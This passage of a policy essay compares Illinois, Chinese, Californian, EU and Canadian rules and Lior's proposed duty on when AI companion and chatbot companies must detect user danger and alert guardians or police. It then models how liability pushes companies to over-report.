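Laws on AI therapy come closer to requiring human judgment. An Illinois law passed in 2025 prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. An Illinois clinic that used the prototype that alerts a supervisor to a trainee's session would probably break this law, even though a clinician decides what to do next. The law keeps a person in charge of therapy, but it also rules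 out some tools that could help a clinician notice danger. It may not cover a general chatbot that nobody offers as therapy.

### China's interim measures

China now requires some AI services to contact another person. Its interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, including companions and emotional support. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction.

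A draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, would have required a human to take over the chat when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions*, called the takeover "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". They also reported an objection by Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

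The final text does not require a human takeover. Under Article 13, in a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), a provider that notices extreme emotions in a user must generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as a suicide attempt, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. An English summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the same duties and also mentions no takeover. The measures require providers to employ suitable content-management staff, but they don't require a person to approve the contact. Software is apparently allowed to detect the danger and send the message by itself.

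Daum's objection was a good reason to change the takeover, though not necessarily to drop it. If the chatbot asked the girl whether she wanted to talk to a counsellor, nobody would appear without warning. The final text still requires that a relative be told, even though it no longer requires a trained stranger to join the chat. That could shock a user more, since someone who feels betrayed by a stranger's arrival might feel worse about a call to her mother.

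The regulator's draft also required providers to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from minors and older people. The final measures extend this to users in general, which widens the duty to send alerts. The draft told providers to report to the authorities when they found that a user posed a major safety risk. The corresponding article now concerns services that pose such a risk and no longer mentions a report, so the final measures drop what could have become a duty to make referrals.

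Article 13 also applies when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. The man with dementia who tells a companion device that his son is taking his money could trigger this duty. If the son is the contact on file, the provider would have to tell him. The article requires providers to protect privacy, which might give them some grounds to withhold information, but it makes no exception for a contact who is causing the harm.

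In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (Dong and Wang, 2026), two Chinese legal scholars criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone. They propose that services assess users' mental condition before allowing access to highly immersive features, and obtain a designated contact's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem. Users could object to their risk rating and have a person review it independently of the automated system. That right would work well for a rating, because the service can restore a feature it wrongly blocked, but not for an alert, because the service cannot take back what it has disclosed. The consent rule could harm a user whose designated contact is an abusive relative, since the relative could stop the user from confiding in the service.

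| Law or proposal | Must the company look for danger? | Who must be told? | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Nobody | Yes, for significant decisions outside the exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Nobody | Usually not, but a person must be able to intervene in high-risk systems |
| California's SB 243 | It must respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | The user, about crisis services | No |
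| Illinois therapy law | No, and it restricts detection | Nobody | Yes, for therapeutic decisions |
| China's draft | Yes | Guardian or emergency contact | A person had to take over the chat |
| China's final measures | Yes | Guardian or emergency contact | No |
| Lior's proposed duty | It must act on serious warnings | Possibly the victim, the authorities or a chosen contact | Not specified |

### A duty to protect for AI companies

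Lior proposes that American courts apply a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. A company that determined that a user posed a serious danger of violence would have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or warning someone. Lior argues there are also reasons to extend the duty to suicide, perhaps by having adults name an emergency contact. Courts would judge whether the company was negligent, so they would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product. The duty would start with conversations that automated systems already flag, which would limit how much private text anyone has to read.

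One of Lior's examples is *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit that a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it. If that is true, doing nothing is hard to defend. But the number of flags does not show how many pointed to suicide, and restricting the account or having a trained person talk with the son might have been better than reporting him to the police.

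Lior also argues that a duty to disclose would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because confidentiality norms are weaker online. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because poor legal protection for chatbot users does not mean that they expect disclosure or would suffer less from it. Many confide in a chatbot because they think nobody will find out.

Lior considers serious objections. Even psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and a content moderator may have no clinical training. The intended victim is often unclear. A broad duty could lead companies to monitor millions of people and let the government obtain information it could not lawfully have searched for itself. It could instead lead companies to stop monitoring so that they never know enough to be liable. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. That seems right for a large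 company with a known problem, but less certain for a small one that never built a detector.

Canadian law already allowed disclosure at the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, but no Canadian statute required a chatbot company to report a dangerous user. PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute for businesses, permits a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It also permits reports to the authorities about crimes that somebody is about to commit. A law that made disclosure mandatory would have to settle how specific and how imminent a threat must be, which OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about. PIPEDA's notice requirement is worth keeping, under which a company that uses the emergency provision must inform the person concerned in writing without delay. None of the six AI companies that Cheon and colleagues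 examined promises to tell users after a referral.

### Liability and over-reporting

A company that fears lawsuits will weigh its own costs, which may differ from the harm to the people concerned. Let S be the average cost to the company of staying silent about a real danger, and D the average cost to it of a wrong disclosure. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the company saves money by disclosing when

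p > D / (S + D)

This threshold has the same form as the earlier one for a justified disclosure, but it uses the company's costs instead of the benefits and harms to people. Suppose one silence in 1,000 about a real danger leads to a $10 million judgment, and one wrong disclosure in 1,000 leads to a $50,000 settlement. Then S is $10,000, D is $50 and the threshold is about 0.5 per cent. In the earlier example, 12 per cent of unreviewed flags were right, so the company would save money by reporting them all to the police, even though the illustrative threshold for a police referral was 75 per cent. The figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of losing users who no longer trust the service. But a law that punishes silence and gives immunity for disclosure makes D even smaller.

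The reporting of child sexual abuse images offers a partial test. American law requires online companies to report such images when they become aware of them, but not to search for them. Companies that fail to report can face heavy fines, while the law largely protects those that do report. The national clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues found that police were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports were urgent. This can happen when reports are easy for companies to send but take police a lot of work to check. The volume does not prove that companies over-report, because many of the reports concerned real abuse images. Threats in conversation are also much more ambiguous than known images.

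The same field provides a practical reason for human review. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched and reported but no Google employee had looked at. A referral may therefore be less useful to the police if nobody at the company has read it. However, the ruling is binding only in some western states, and it concerned image files, not text.

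Human review did not protect a father in San Francisco whose case The New York Times described in 2022. He had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company, which has people review such flags, reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. He could find out who had made the decision and prove it wrong, but he still had no effective way to contest it.

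Liability can also lead companies to withdraw a service. Around the time China's measures took effect, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen, which have roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down user-created personas on about ten days' notice. Just Security describes users mourning companions modelled on dead relatives. The companies were responding mainly to broad rules against emotional dependence, not to the duty to contact relatives. The fines are small, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* gives a maximum of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, where a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is probably a stronger threat.

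Lawmakers could reduce the pressure to over-report by holding companies responsible for reporting wrongly as well as for wrongly failing to report. They could protect a company from lawsuits over an honest decision of either kind only if it had followed a published threshold, had the case examined by someone with the power to refuse disclosure, and recorded its reasons at the time. They could also require the company to tell the girl promptly what it had sent and to whom, through a channel the partner can't read. Without that information she could not correct a mistake, complain, or judge whether it was safe to go home after school.
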